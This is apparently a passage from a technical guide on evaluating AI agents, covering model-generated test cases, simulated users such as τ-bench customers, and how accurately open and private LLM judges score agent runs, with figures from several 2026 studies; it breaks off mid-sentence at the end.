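Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, compared two small open-weight models with a proprietary one. They took a set of conversations in which an assistant recommends tourist attractions and removed 90% of those about certain kinds of attraction, such as sport and culture. Each model then wrote new conversations, with tool calls and answers, to fill the gap. The researchers scored the results from 0 to 1 on validity (whether the tool calls and answers fulfil the request), fidelity (how closely the cases resemble the originals) and diversity:

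| Test writer | Validity | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B (open) | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini (proprietary) | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

By these figures, the open models wrote cases that made sense but resembled the real conversations less. An agent could do well on such tests and still struggle with real users' requests.

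The validity scores are less certain than they look, because a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model assigned them. Its agreement with people on 100 samples was 0.61 by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. That makes it a useful judge, but far from reliable enough to distinguish 0.98 from 0.99. The open models that wrote the tests were also far smaller than gpt-oss-120b, which might well do better.

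In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether a team would choose the same agent using generated test cases as it would using the originals. A model wrote new conversations after seeing between zero and five examples, and Llama 3.1 8B supplied the tool calls and answers. Three agents then took both the original and the generated tests. In five of seven variants, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.5. With three agents and no ties, this means that two adjacent agents had swapped places. One close result can cause a swap when there are so few agents, but a team choosing between two similar agents would also be relying on close results.

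The choice of test writer can also have a large effect on difficulty. In *EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026), eight models each wrote six security exercises, and all eight then attempted the full set of 48. The researchers put every exercise through the same checks and discarded any that a designated model solved completely. They then averaged the other seven models' scores on each writer's exercises. On a scale from 0 to 10, the three hardest sets, all written by OpenAI models, averaged 3.23, 3.97 and 4.20, while the next-hardest averaged 6.37. One odd exercise could shift an average over six, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of more than two points.

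Keren and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked models to make existing tasks harder, for example by making the simulated customer vaguer or adding a fully booked flight on the right route. Agents' success rates fell by 36–55% when a Gemini 3 model revised the tasks and by 16–37% when GPT-5.2 did. A pass rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which model wrote the tests, and a team that changes its test-writing model between releases can't compare the scores.

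Even a strong model can struggle to write varied test cases. Keren and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna for 100 sequences of airline tool calls and got 56 distinct ones. Their method, TASTE, produced 68 distinct ones in a sample of sequences of the same lengths. In TASTE's sequences, 84% of the short runs of consecutive tools were unique, compared with 49% in GPT-6 Luna's. The average number of edits needed to turn one sequence into another was nearly equal for the two methods.

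TASTE samples plausible sequences of tool calls, groups similar ones, picks a representative sequence from each group, and then has a model write a story that requires those calls. IBM's `generate` command starts with the stories instead, so the variety of the tests depends largely on the person who writes the stories. That person could adapt TASTE's approach by listing the combinations of tools that the agent should handle and writing at least one story for each.

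With GPT-5.2 playing the customer, an agent based on Gemini 3 Flash passed 82% of the corrected τ²-Bench airline tasks but 56% of TASTE's, which are broader and harder. On shop tasks, its pass rate fell from 87% on τ²-Bench to 55% on TASTE. TASTE's tasks cost about $2.50 each to write, make harder and check, so cost is unlikely to stop a company from using similar methods.

### Checking the cases before using them

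The easiest check is to run the reference itself. A script makes the expected tool calls and gives the expected answer, and the framework scores it like any other agent. The script should score 100%. Guo and colleagues run every exercise's reference solution through the scoring code before they consider the exercise further. In Suedbroecker's example, this check could have exposed the two spellings of the tool's name if the script had sent its calls through the deployed platform. A second script that does nothing should score zero, and any case it passes needs a stricter reference.

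Running the reference checks only that the calls work, not that they answer the user's question. The flight lookup for "What can you do for me?" ran without errors but didn't answer the question. Singh and colleagues also replayed their references, and their reviewers still found 101 tasks to correct.

Human review is therefore hard to avoid. In their audit of existing tests, Vaghasiya and colleagues spent 89 hours on 496 tasks, just under 11 minutes each. At that pace, reviewing 50 generated cases would take about nine hours, perhaps less because those reviewers were reading whole agent runs. It helps if the reviewer reads the story and decides what the agent should do before looking at the reference, because a plausible reference is easy to accept.

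Reviewers can also test the matching rule. For *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), which tests agents on tools that sometimes fail, people judged the answers in 100 sampled cases and compared their verdicts with the exact-match results. A team could do the same with 20 or 30 real runs to see whether exact matching rejects answers a person would accept.

Other models can reduce human work by attempting each task. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) uses several kinds of open-source agents for this. One condition for accepting a task is that the generated checking code and two model-based judges agree on all six attempts. It helps to use models from a different family than the test writer, because a model that misreads a story when writing the reference may misread it the same way when checking.

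The drawback is that validators also reject valid tasks that they find too hard, which makes the remaining tests easier. Keren and colleagues give their validator hints to limit this. It sees the expected tool calls in shuffled order with some of the arguments hidden, and has to work out the rest by talking to the simulated user. They tested it on the τ²-Bench tasks whose validity they already knew:

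| Tasks | Valid tasks accepted | Accepted tasks that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 75% | 100% |
| Retail | 83% | 97% |

Almost all the tasks the validator accepted were valid, partly because most of the tasks it was given were valid. Judging from the retail figures, it accepted about two of the nine invalid tasks. Even with hints, it also rejected about a quarter of the valid airline tasks. Gemini 3 Flash both wrote and validated TASTE's tasks, so it could have misread something the same way in both roles and missed the error.

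A task that every agent fails should be checked, because it may be too hard or its reference answer may be wrong. *SearchArt* (2026), which generates questions for search agents, has a model attempt each question several times. One correct answer is evidence that the question and its reference answer fit together. If every attempt fails, the question goes on to a stronger check. But such tasks can be sound. Keren and colleagues read all 15 tasks that none of their agents had solved and judged every one valid.

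Teams that use IBM's framework can run a version of this check without new software. One line in the agent's configuration file sets its language model, so they can make two or three copies of the agent with models from different makers and run each on the generated cases. If every copy fails a case, a person should read it before the team counts it against the agent. A sample of the cases every copy passes is also worth reading, since some may pass for the wrong reason.

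## How much does the simulated user affect an agent's score?

Even when a test case is correct, the agent learns its details only from the simulated user. At the beginning of the HR conversation, the agent doesn't know the username, the start date or the end date. The simulator can supply them one at a time as the agent asks, give all three in its first reply, or get one wrong. It also approves or rejects what the agent proposes, and can end the conversation.

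Several research groups have measured the effect by changing the user while keeping the agent and tasks fixed. In one comparison of seven simulators, the same agent's average score varied by 15 percentage points. Scores with people playing the user differed from those with simulators.

### τ-bench: a customer with hidden instructions

Most of these experiments use τ-bench or its successor. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays a customer and talks to a service agent. The agent never sees the customer's instructions. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. The instructions also describe her as in debt,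 sad and very brief.

Code scores the result in two parts:

reward = r_action × r_output

The first part is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the reference actions would produce, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required string, here "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can look things up in any order, and the conversation can take any course. τ-bench is well suited to studying simulators because no language model judges the outcome, so changing the simulator can't also change the judge.

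The simulated customer can still change the database, though. If it asks for the exchange when the reference outcome is the return, an agent that complies will fail. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote each set of instructions to allow only one outcome, and ran every retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguous ones. Some problems remained. In one run, the simulated customer didn't check a lamp's features before accepting the agent's recommendation. The researchers suggest that real customers do this too and that a good agent should cope with it. That is reasonable, but it means that a score partly depends on how careful the simulated customer was.

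The database check can also go wrong when a team connects τ-bench to its own scoring code. The reward function resets the database and runs the reference actions to get the expected result, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) used code that scored each run again after the session, so it compared the reference solution with itself. When Chen replayed the agents' tool calls on a clean database, measured success over 4,320 runs fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The score from τ-bench's own runner does not have this fault.

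Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has tools as well, such as one that switches off airplane mode on a simulated phone. Their prompt tells the customer to "disclose information progressively" and to wait until the agent asks for a detail. People then read 200 conversations and looked for mistakes by the simulator:

| Domain | Conversations with a simulator error | With an error that made the task impossible |
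|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% |

At those rates, even a perfect agent could pass only about 87% of airline runs. Wrong references limit scores in the same way. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the tools, which leave the simulator less to make up. GPT-4.1 played the customer in all of these conversations, and newer models may do better.

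### One agent, seven simulated customers

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested newer simulators on 375 tasks from the current τ²-bench: 114 in telecom, 50 in airline, 114 in retail and 97 in banking. GPT-5.5 was always the agent, and seven models took turns playing the customer.

Besides the agent's reward, they measured whether each simulator followed its own instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote between four and eight criteria for each task, such as not giving a phone number before the agent asks for it. Each criterion had to quote the instruction it came from, and a second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, reviewed the criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which simulator had taken part. For run *i*, let *f*ᵢ be 1 if the simulator met every criterion that applied and 0 if it broke any. The User Fidelity Score is the average over *N* runs:

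UFS = (1/N) Σ *f*ᵢ

This is a strict measure. With an average of 5.7 criteria per task, a simulator that met each one 96% of the time, independently of the others, would score only about 0.79.

| Simulator | Weights | Agent's mean reward | Fidelity score | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | private | 0.796 | 0.864 | $0.056 |
| Gemma 4 31B | open | 0.737 | 0.845 | $0.018 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | private | 0.784 | 0.778 | $0.184 |
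| Gemma 4 26B | open | 0.720 | 0.759 | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | private | 0.720 | 0.752 | $0.006 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | open | 0.779 | 0.612 | $0.025 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | private | 0.644 | 0.599 | $0.014 |

The agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the simulator. One simulator, GPT-5.4-mini, accounts for half of that range, and without it the lowest score is 0.720. In retail the agent's score ranged from 0.588 to 0.886, but in banking, where it did poorly with every simulator, the scores were within 0.05 of each other.

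A simulator with a low fidelity score didn't always give the agent a low reward. Qwen broke its instructions almost as often as GPT-5.4-mini, yet the agent scored 13.5 points higher with Qwen, and on airline tasks it scored higher with Qwen than with any other simulator. Across all seven simulators, the simulated customer broke its instructions at least once in 24.4% of the runs that the agent passed.

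### Why early disclosure hardly changes the reward

The most common breach, with 480 cases, was giving information too early. In one telecom task, a customer called John Smith has a phone that shows no service. Qwen, playing the customer, opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002," so the agent didn't have to ask who was calling. The reward depends only on whether the phone works at the end, so a run with this shortcut can still earn full marks.

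Jain and Sandhu compared the agent's pass rate in runs with and without each kind of breach. Early disclosure lowered the pass rate by 4.3 points on average, but the agent did slightly better with it in more than half of the comparisons. The pass rate fell by 51.5 points when the simulator departed from its goal, for example by accepting an outcome that its instructions ruled out, but this happened in only 134 cases.

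Early disclosure reduced the agent's work. In successful runs where the simulated customer disclosed too much, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average. Part of this difference could come from the tasks themselves, if simulators tend to over-share on tasks that need fewer calls anyway, but it appeared with all seven simulators. The agent also took more turns on average with simulators that had higher fidelity scores, with a correlation of 0.955.

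The simulated user's effect on the score would be easy to miss in the HR case. Suppose an agent wrongly assumes the current month when a user gives no dates. If the simulator gives details only when asked, the agent would look up the wrong period and fail. But if the simulator gives the username and both dates in its first reply, the agent's tool calls, arguments and answer would all match the reference, and the test would miss the fault.

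A team can't identify a bad simulator from the agent's scores. On telecom tasks, the agent scored 0.947 whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini simulated the user, although Sonnet followed all its instructions in 47% of runs and GPT-4.1-mini in 74%.

### Open and hosted simulators

The three open-weight models simulated users about as well as the four private ones, with average fidelity scores of 0.74 and 0.75, and scores varied far more within each group than between the two. Gemma 4 31B came second, less than two points behind Gemini 3.5 Flash, at under a third of the cost. At the listed price, it could play the customer in all 375 tasks for about $7, compared with $69 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which followed its instructions less often.

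The open models made different mistakes when simulating users. Most of Qwen's mistakes were giving the agent information too early, and when Jain and Sandhu left out the criteria on early disclosure, Qwen rose from sixth place to third, while Gemma 4 26B fell from fourth to last. In one run, Gemma told the agent "I'm turning off this Airplane Mode now" but never called the tool, so the phone stayed in airplane mode. Qwen would therefore be a poor choice for testing whether an agent asks the right questions, and Gemma 4 26B for testing whether an agent can guide a user through a repair.

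Jain and Sandhu ran each task once per simulator, so small differences mean little. On the 50 airline tasks, scores of 0.84 and 0.88 differ by only two tasks. But the 15-point gap between the highest and lowest overall scores is about five times its standard error, too large to be due to chance. The models also ran with different settings. Qwen reasoned before each reply and the Gemma models did not, so another configuration might change their ranking.

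The fidelity scores are less reliable than the rewards, because the same model wrote the criteria and graded the runs. One author checked ten tasks in full and another 50 criteria and judgments, but nobody else reviewed them. A separate check that used no model found 54 telecom runs in which the simulated customer failed to perform an expected action on the phone, yet the model had graded 23 of these runs as meeting every criterion. The grading evidently misses some failures, so the true share of flawed passes could be higher than 24.4%.

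Other experiments support the main finding that the simulator matters. In *GAUGE* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent averaged 0.32 on retail tasks when the same model played the customer and 0.21 when GPT-5.4 did, with 216 runs each. Average scores can also hide the simulator's effect. When Chen changed the simulated customer's language, average success did not clearly change, but the rate at which one agent's runs broke down changed by a factor of two to ten.

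### What happened when people played the customer

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. They gave the same tasks to 31 simulators, nine of them general-purpose open models. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and the highest rate was 77.8%.

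The transcripts suggest why. A person returning an air purifier answered a request for identification with "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later answered a question about the order with "I am not sure". GPT-4o, in the same role, wrote full sentences, said at once that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns, compared with the person's eight. Across the tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49%.

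Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined six measures into a 0-to-100 index of how closely a simulator resembles people. Four compare behaviour: style, how much information the user gives and when, how the user asks for clarification, and signs of frustration or a change of approach. The other two compare the agent's success rate and the ratings users give afterwards. Different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. The best simulator, the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

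IBM's current default, gpt-oss-120b, scored 67.8 and came 13th of the 31. It was the least human-like of the nine open models in how much information it gave as the user, and when. Llama 3.3 70B, which IBM used to recommend for London, Tokyo and Toronto, scored 64.6. These figures are based on τ-bench's prompt, and the models may behave differently with IBM's own prompt for the simulated user.

It is hard to make a simulated user realistic through prompting. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back after errors. It became less polite and revealed less at the start, as people do, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as they did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the 50 tasks they tried.

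*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an older agent, GPT-4o, on all 115 retail tasks with different models simulating the user. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the simulator to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and was 71.3% with the open model Kimi-K2-Thinking. People from four countries then played the customer on 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty.

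The average success rate on these 18 tasks was 50% with GPT-4o as the customer and 45.2% with participants from the United States. That looks close, but the average conceals larger errors in both directions. Seshadri and colleagues measured them with a calibration error, where *i* is the difficulty level and *w*ᵢ its share of the human conversations:

error = Σ *w*ᵢ |successᵢ with people − successᵢ with the simulator|

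For US participants, the gap between simulated and human success rates was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks that the agent never completed with the simulator, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks that it completed 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably an artefact, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and an agent that fails a task five times may well succeed on a sixth run with the same simulator.

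The simulator also represented some people better than others. The success rate was 50.6% for white participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 points respectively. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. A company that tested its HR agent only with a simulator would have no warning that the agent might serve some staff much worse than others.

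Some failures with human customers are the customer's fault. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated users, and held the user alone responsible for 62% of the human failures and 40% of the simulated ones. The human users misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it. Participants in both studies were playing a role for a researcher, and someone with a real refund at stake might take more care or lose patience sooner.

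### Obeying the instructions or resembling people

Jain and Sandhu check whether the simulator followed the test's instructions, which they say isn't a measure of realism. In the two studies with people, Zhou, Sun and colleagues instead ask whether the simulator behaves like a person.

The two standards often agree. In the prompting experiment, people put 32% of their words into their first two messages, while GPT-5-mini with the normal prompt put 43%, so a simulator that waits for questions is both more obedient and more lifelike. The standards conflict over mistakes. A simulated employee who misreads the story and asks for February would be realistic, but the HR agent would then fail the test despite having done nothing wrong.

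If the simulated user follows the story, a pass shows that the agent can collect the details and complete the task with a cooperative user, and a drop in the score after a software update is a good reason to look for a fault in the agent. These scores don't show what proportion of real employees would get their time-off dates. To estimate that, the team needs a simulator that resembles its staff, including the terse and confused ones, and some evidence from the staff themselves.

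No model appears in both UserProxyBench and the 31-simulator study, so we can't tell from their rankings whether obedient simulators also tend to be lifelike. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared six simulators on 351 real work sessions and found that the one that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like the original users.

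They also gave simulators deliberate faults to test whether existing quality measures would detect them. In one test, they told the simulated user to excuse a particular agent's errors. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the four existing sets of measures they tried detected the fault. Their own measure of resemblance to real users could also miss a fault. Their normal simulator wrote more messages than real users did, so cutting its conversations short made it seem more human, even though it now left before checking the work.

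A very small open model can convincingly play a customer after training on real conversations. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained several customer simulators on about 88,000 technical-support chats from a telecommunications company. When volunteers compared conversations for realism, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters did about as well as real customers, and the much larger GPT-4o-mini came last. But the volunteers rated GPT-4o-mini's customers as more coherent than those of two other trained models, so realism and coherence are partly separate. Veyret and colleagues didn't test whether their simulators give an agent a more accurate score. In the 31-simulator study, all four models specially trained to act like users or people gave success rates below the human figure. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to trouble following complicated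 instructions.

### The case for simulators

None of these researchers recommends giving up simulators. Zhou, Sun and colleagues value them for fast, repeatable experiments and for comparing many agents. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that pace, the 495 human conversations in the larger study would take nearly 80 hours for one agent, and a team would have to pay for new conversations after every change. Barres and colleagues could run all 279 of their tasks once with a simulated user for about $40, including the cost of the agent.

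Repeating a task with a simulated user shows how consistently an agent succeeds. Yao and colleagues ran the same tasks many times with a simulated customer that worded the request differently each time. A GPT-4o agent succeeded in about 61% of single retail runs, but its chance of succeeding in eight out of eight runs of the same task was below 25%. This would be hard to measure with human users, because they remember the task after the first attempt.

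Simulators may also be better at comparing agents than at predicting a success rate. If an over-helpful simulated customer adds ten points to every agent's score, the ranking stays the same. But such a customer might well help agents more if they are worse at asking questions, which would narrow or even reverse the gap between two agents. UserProxyBench and *Lost in Simulation* each used only one agent, so neither can confirm that simulators preserve rankings.

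A team can check for this by scoring its agents with a second simulator. In IBM's framework, it should change the simulator through `llm_user_config`, because changing `EVAL_MODEL` would also replace the judge and make it unclear which change affected the scores. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also recommend having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, including easy and hard ones from each domain, and checking whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. For an HR agent, the team could ask a few colleagues who haven't seen the test cases to each play nwaters once, then compare what they type with what the simulator wrote.

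## How accurately do large open models judge agent runs?

When the conversation with the simulated user ends, the judge decides whether the agent did its job. In published comparisons, the better open models, including IBM's default, gpt-oss-120b, judge about as well as the private models tested alongside them. But when the request was vague and there was no reference, judges of every size did only slightly better than one that gave everything full marks. Models judged better when they could inspect what the agent had changed than when they read only a record of the run.

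### What 90% agreement can hide

To measure a judge, researchers need runs whose correct verdict they already know, usually from people or from code. Suppose a company's staff read 100 runs of the HR agent and find 90 good and 10 bad. Two judges then grade the same runs, with these invented results:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Good runs passed, out of 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Bad runs failed, out of 10 | 0 | 9 |
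| Raw agreement with staff | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 90% |
| Specificity | 0% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

Raw agreement is the share of runs on which the judge and the staff give the same verdict. Both judges reach 90%, but Judge A does so by passing every run, so it would never flag a broken agent. Sensitivity is the share of good runs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad runs that it fails. Together, these two measures distinguish the judges, because Judge A's specificity is 0%.

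Cohen's kappa puts the comparison into one number by removing the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. The staff pass 90% of runs and Judge B passes 82%, so by chance they would both pass a run 0.90 × 0.82 = 73.8% of the time and both fail it 0.10 × 0.18 = 1.8% of the time. So p_e is 0.756, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.756) / (1 − 0.756) = 0.59. For Judge A, p_e is 0.90, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

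Kappa also depends on the share of runs that are bad. If half the runs were bad and Judge B kept the same sensitivity and specificity, its kappa would rise to 0.80. Kappas from different test sets are therefore hard to compare.

For a team deciding whether to release an agent, specificity is usually the figure to worry about, since a low value means that the evaluator passes many faulty runs. It is also the hardest to measure when most runs pass. If an evaluator catches nine of only ten bad runs, its true specificity could plausibly be from about 60% to 98%. A team can collect more failures by breaking its agent on purpose, for example by removing a tool or swapping in a much weaker model.

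Even a good judge can produce an inaccurate pass rate. Judge B would estimate the HR agent's pass rate at 82% when the true rate is 90%, but a team that knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct the estimate.

### Marking tool calls without running them

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of gpt-oss-120b as a judge. It uses 3,808 generated workplace tasks, each with 8 to 19 available tools and a reference plan of two to five tool calls. Five models wrote a plan of tool calls for each task, and six judges marked the plans. Nobody executed the calls, so the judges never had to interpret a tool's output or follow a conversation with a user, both of which are part of judging a finished run.

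In one task, a customer asks whether a purchase of $184.73 at about 9:45 a.m. is unusual. The reference has one call to analyse the time, one to analyse the amount and a third to combine the results. Each task came in three versions, and the hard version left more for the model to infer from the request.

The judges gave 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of four things: the choice of tools, the structure of the arguments, the order of the calls and how much of the request they covered. A program scored the same four by comparing the plan with the reference. If the program gives *p* and the judge gives *l*, the match is

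1 − |p − l|

and a judge's alignment is the average match, as a percentage. This differs from raw agreement because a judge gets partial credit for a near miss. It also makes a simple baseline possible. A judge that always gives full marks has an alignment equal to the plans' own average score, which was about 75% for the hard requests.

These are the averages over the five models' plans for the hard requests:

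| Judge | Weights | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | open | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 82.7% | 78.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | open | 80.9% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | private | 80.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | private | 80.2% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | private | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| Full marks for everything | – | 75.5% | 75.5% |

With a reference, the two larger open models did better than all three private ones. Without one, the six judges were within two points of each other, and none was much better than the baseline. Verma and colleagues describe this as a ceiling of 77–82% that a larger model can't exceed. Scores for individual pairs of judge and plan writer ranged more widely, from 69% to 85%, mostly because some models wrote better plans than others. On the plans that Llama 3.3 70B wrote, a judge that always gave full marks would have scored 84.5%,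 and the best judges scored 84.6%.

Prometheus-2, an open model trained specifically for judging, did much worse than the general-purpose models. Its alignment on the hard requests was about 60% without a reference and 58% with one, well below that of a judge that never found fault. A specialised judge is therefore not necessarily a safer choice.

The private judges in the table are no longer their makers' best models, so the open models' lead may not hold against current ones.

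### Why the judges converge

Part of the explanation is that the prompt used without a reference made full marks the default. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to half marks, average alignment on the hard requests rose by 5.6 points for plans from the weakest model and 4.1 points for plans from Llama 3.1 8B, but by one point or less for plans from the other three. A lenient default evidently makes bad work harder to detect, especially when the agent is weak.

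Because the judges nearly always give full marks, they often agree by chance, which makes them seem to confirm each other. Without a reference, two judges gave the same mark 93% of the time on average, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.56. Averaging all six judges' marks did no better than the best single judge, because the judges tended to miss the same mistakes.

The scoring program also causes some of the disagreement. In the purchase example, Llama 3.3 70B analysed the amount before the time. Neither call depends on the other, but the program compares the order position by position, so it gave 0.33 for sequence. QwQ-32B gave full marks, which seems right, but this lowered its alignment. IBM's goal graph can allow either order in a case like this.

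The program also checks only argument names. A plan that looked up nwaters's schedule with the wrong end date would lose no points, and a judge that noticed the wrong date would score worse than one that didn't. So the 78% measures how closely the judges match a particular set of rules, and their actual accuracy could be higher or lower.

Some of the hard requests may have been too vague for their references. Three models checked whether the rewritten requests in a sample of 198 tasks still called for the original tools. For 77% of the tasks, all three agreed that the hard version did. GPT-5.4 raised most of the objections, and the other two accepted nearly all of the rewrites.

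To see how far the program could be trusted, annotators reviewed its marks for 120 hard plans and accepted 93% of them. Measured against the annotators' corrected marks, the judges, which had seen the reference, scored as follows:

| Judge | Alignment with the program | Alignment with people |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.2% | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.1% | 74.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 74.3% |
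| GPT-5.4 | 78.7% | 71.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.0% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3% | 68.0% |

This is encouraging for teams that use IBM's default, but only one person reviewed each plan, and that person had already seen the program's marks. Reviewers who hadn't seen the marks might disagree more often with both the program and gpt-oss-120b.

Alignment also doesn't show whether a judge scores too high or too low. On average, gpt-oss-120b gave marks 0.05 to 0.10 higher than the program's, depending on which model had written the plans. GPT-5.4's average marks were within 0.04 of the program's, above or below. A team that relies on gpt-oss-120b should therefore suspect that its scores are somewhat too high and check passes at least as carefully as failures.

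None of these figures gives the sensitivity or specificity of a pass-or-fail judge such as the one behind IBM's assertions. Verma and colleagues converted their marks to a two-way verdict, and gpt-oss-120b's alignment rose to 95%. But the conversion counted every half mark as correct, so it favored judges that gave half marks.

### When a reference misleads the judge

Seeing a reference raised gpt-oss-120b's alignment on the hard requests by 4.6 points. Over all levels of difficulty, it lowered the alignment of two of the private judges, GPT-5.4 by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9.

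In one example, a user whose cloud-computing bill is running well above normal asks whether it will exceed the budget. The plan's first call needs a predicted trend, which the user hasn't supplied. Gemini flagged this problem when it was given no reference. When it was given the reference, it classed the two calls as independent and gave full marks for their order.

Verma and colleagues then gave the judges a reference from a different task. Gemini's alignment on hard requests was 84.6% with no reference and 78.9% with either the right reference or the wrong one. QwQ-32B did about as well with the wrong reference as with none, so it seems to have ignored the irrelevant material. Verma and colleagues didn't report this test for gpt-oss-120b.

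A team can repeat the experiment with only 20 or 30 runs by shuffling their references and checking whether its judge flags the mismatches. This is worth doing when a model wrote the references, because some of them are probably wrong. The team should also try a few references with small errors, since a single wrong date is harder to spot than a reference from another task.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, try to limit this problem through the judge's instructions. The judge compares a plan with an expert's solution, which the prompt describes as one valid way to do the task. If the agent took another route, the judge has to assess whether that route would also succeed. It then checks separately for six kinds of error, including misunderstanding the goal, leaving out part of the task and misusing a tool. A different order of steps does not count as an error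 if the plan still works.

Under those rules, the plan that analysed the amount before the time would lose no marks. AgentJudgeBench's program treats the reference as the only correct order, so it marked the plan down. Because the two benchmarks use references differently, whether a reference helps a judge in one is little evidence of whether it would in the other. The more flexible instructions suit real agents better, since there is often more than one good route, but they also depend more on the judge's own ability.

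Sun and colleagues' main judge is a private model that its provider can update at any time, which is a good reason to want an alternative. In calibrating possible judges, they identified Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model, as a strong option for teams that want to run their own. However, it has 397 billion weights, so it needs about as much memory as Llama 3.1 405B.

### What helps, and what makes little difference

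The wording of the judge's task can matter more than the judge's settings. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, Verma and colleagues compared a free-form request for an assessment with a rubric that asked for a mark and a one-sentence reason for each of the four criteria. The rubric raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points when the judge had a reference.

The gain from separate criteria was smaller for QwQ-32B on a weak model's plans, at 3.9 points for easy requests and 2.4 for medium ones. For hard requests, the free-form version did slightly better. Separate criteria are still a sensible starting point, partly because a person can see which criterion the judge got wrong.

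Letting the judge reason at length made almost no difference, and neither did temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices. Switching off QwQ-32B's reasoning changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points. Raising gpt-oss-120b's temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 changed the average by at most 0.25 points, though individual verdicts can change without affecting the average. Both results are for short plans that a judge can check line by line, so they may not apply to long conversations.

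### A consistent judge can be consistently wrong

A common way to check a judge is to run it several times on the same cases. The judge is unreliable if its verdicts keep changing, but consistent verdicts may still be wrong.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of answers and collected about 541,000 judgments. They presented each pair in both orders, since a fair judge should prefer the same answer wherever it appears. The small open model Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but the share of its verdicts that favoured the first answer was 19 percentage points from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a gap of 12.5 points. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap was under 4 points.

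The order of answers can't affect a judge that grades one run at a time, but the judge can have other consistent biases. If it accepts any confident claim that the agent finished the job, it will accept the same false claim each time the grading is repeated.

Some statistics that seem to measure a judge hardly depend on it. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines KR-20, an educational testing coefficient that shows whether the yes-or-no items in a test tend to be passed or failed together. It was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on a set of answers and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. The coefficient mostly reflected the answers, so it couldn't show whether the judge had marked them correctly.

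Norman and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with known correct ones. One of their tests, JudgeBench, contains 350 pairs of answers in fields such as mathematics and coding, with labels based on which answer is correct. Both kinds of model vary widely:

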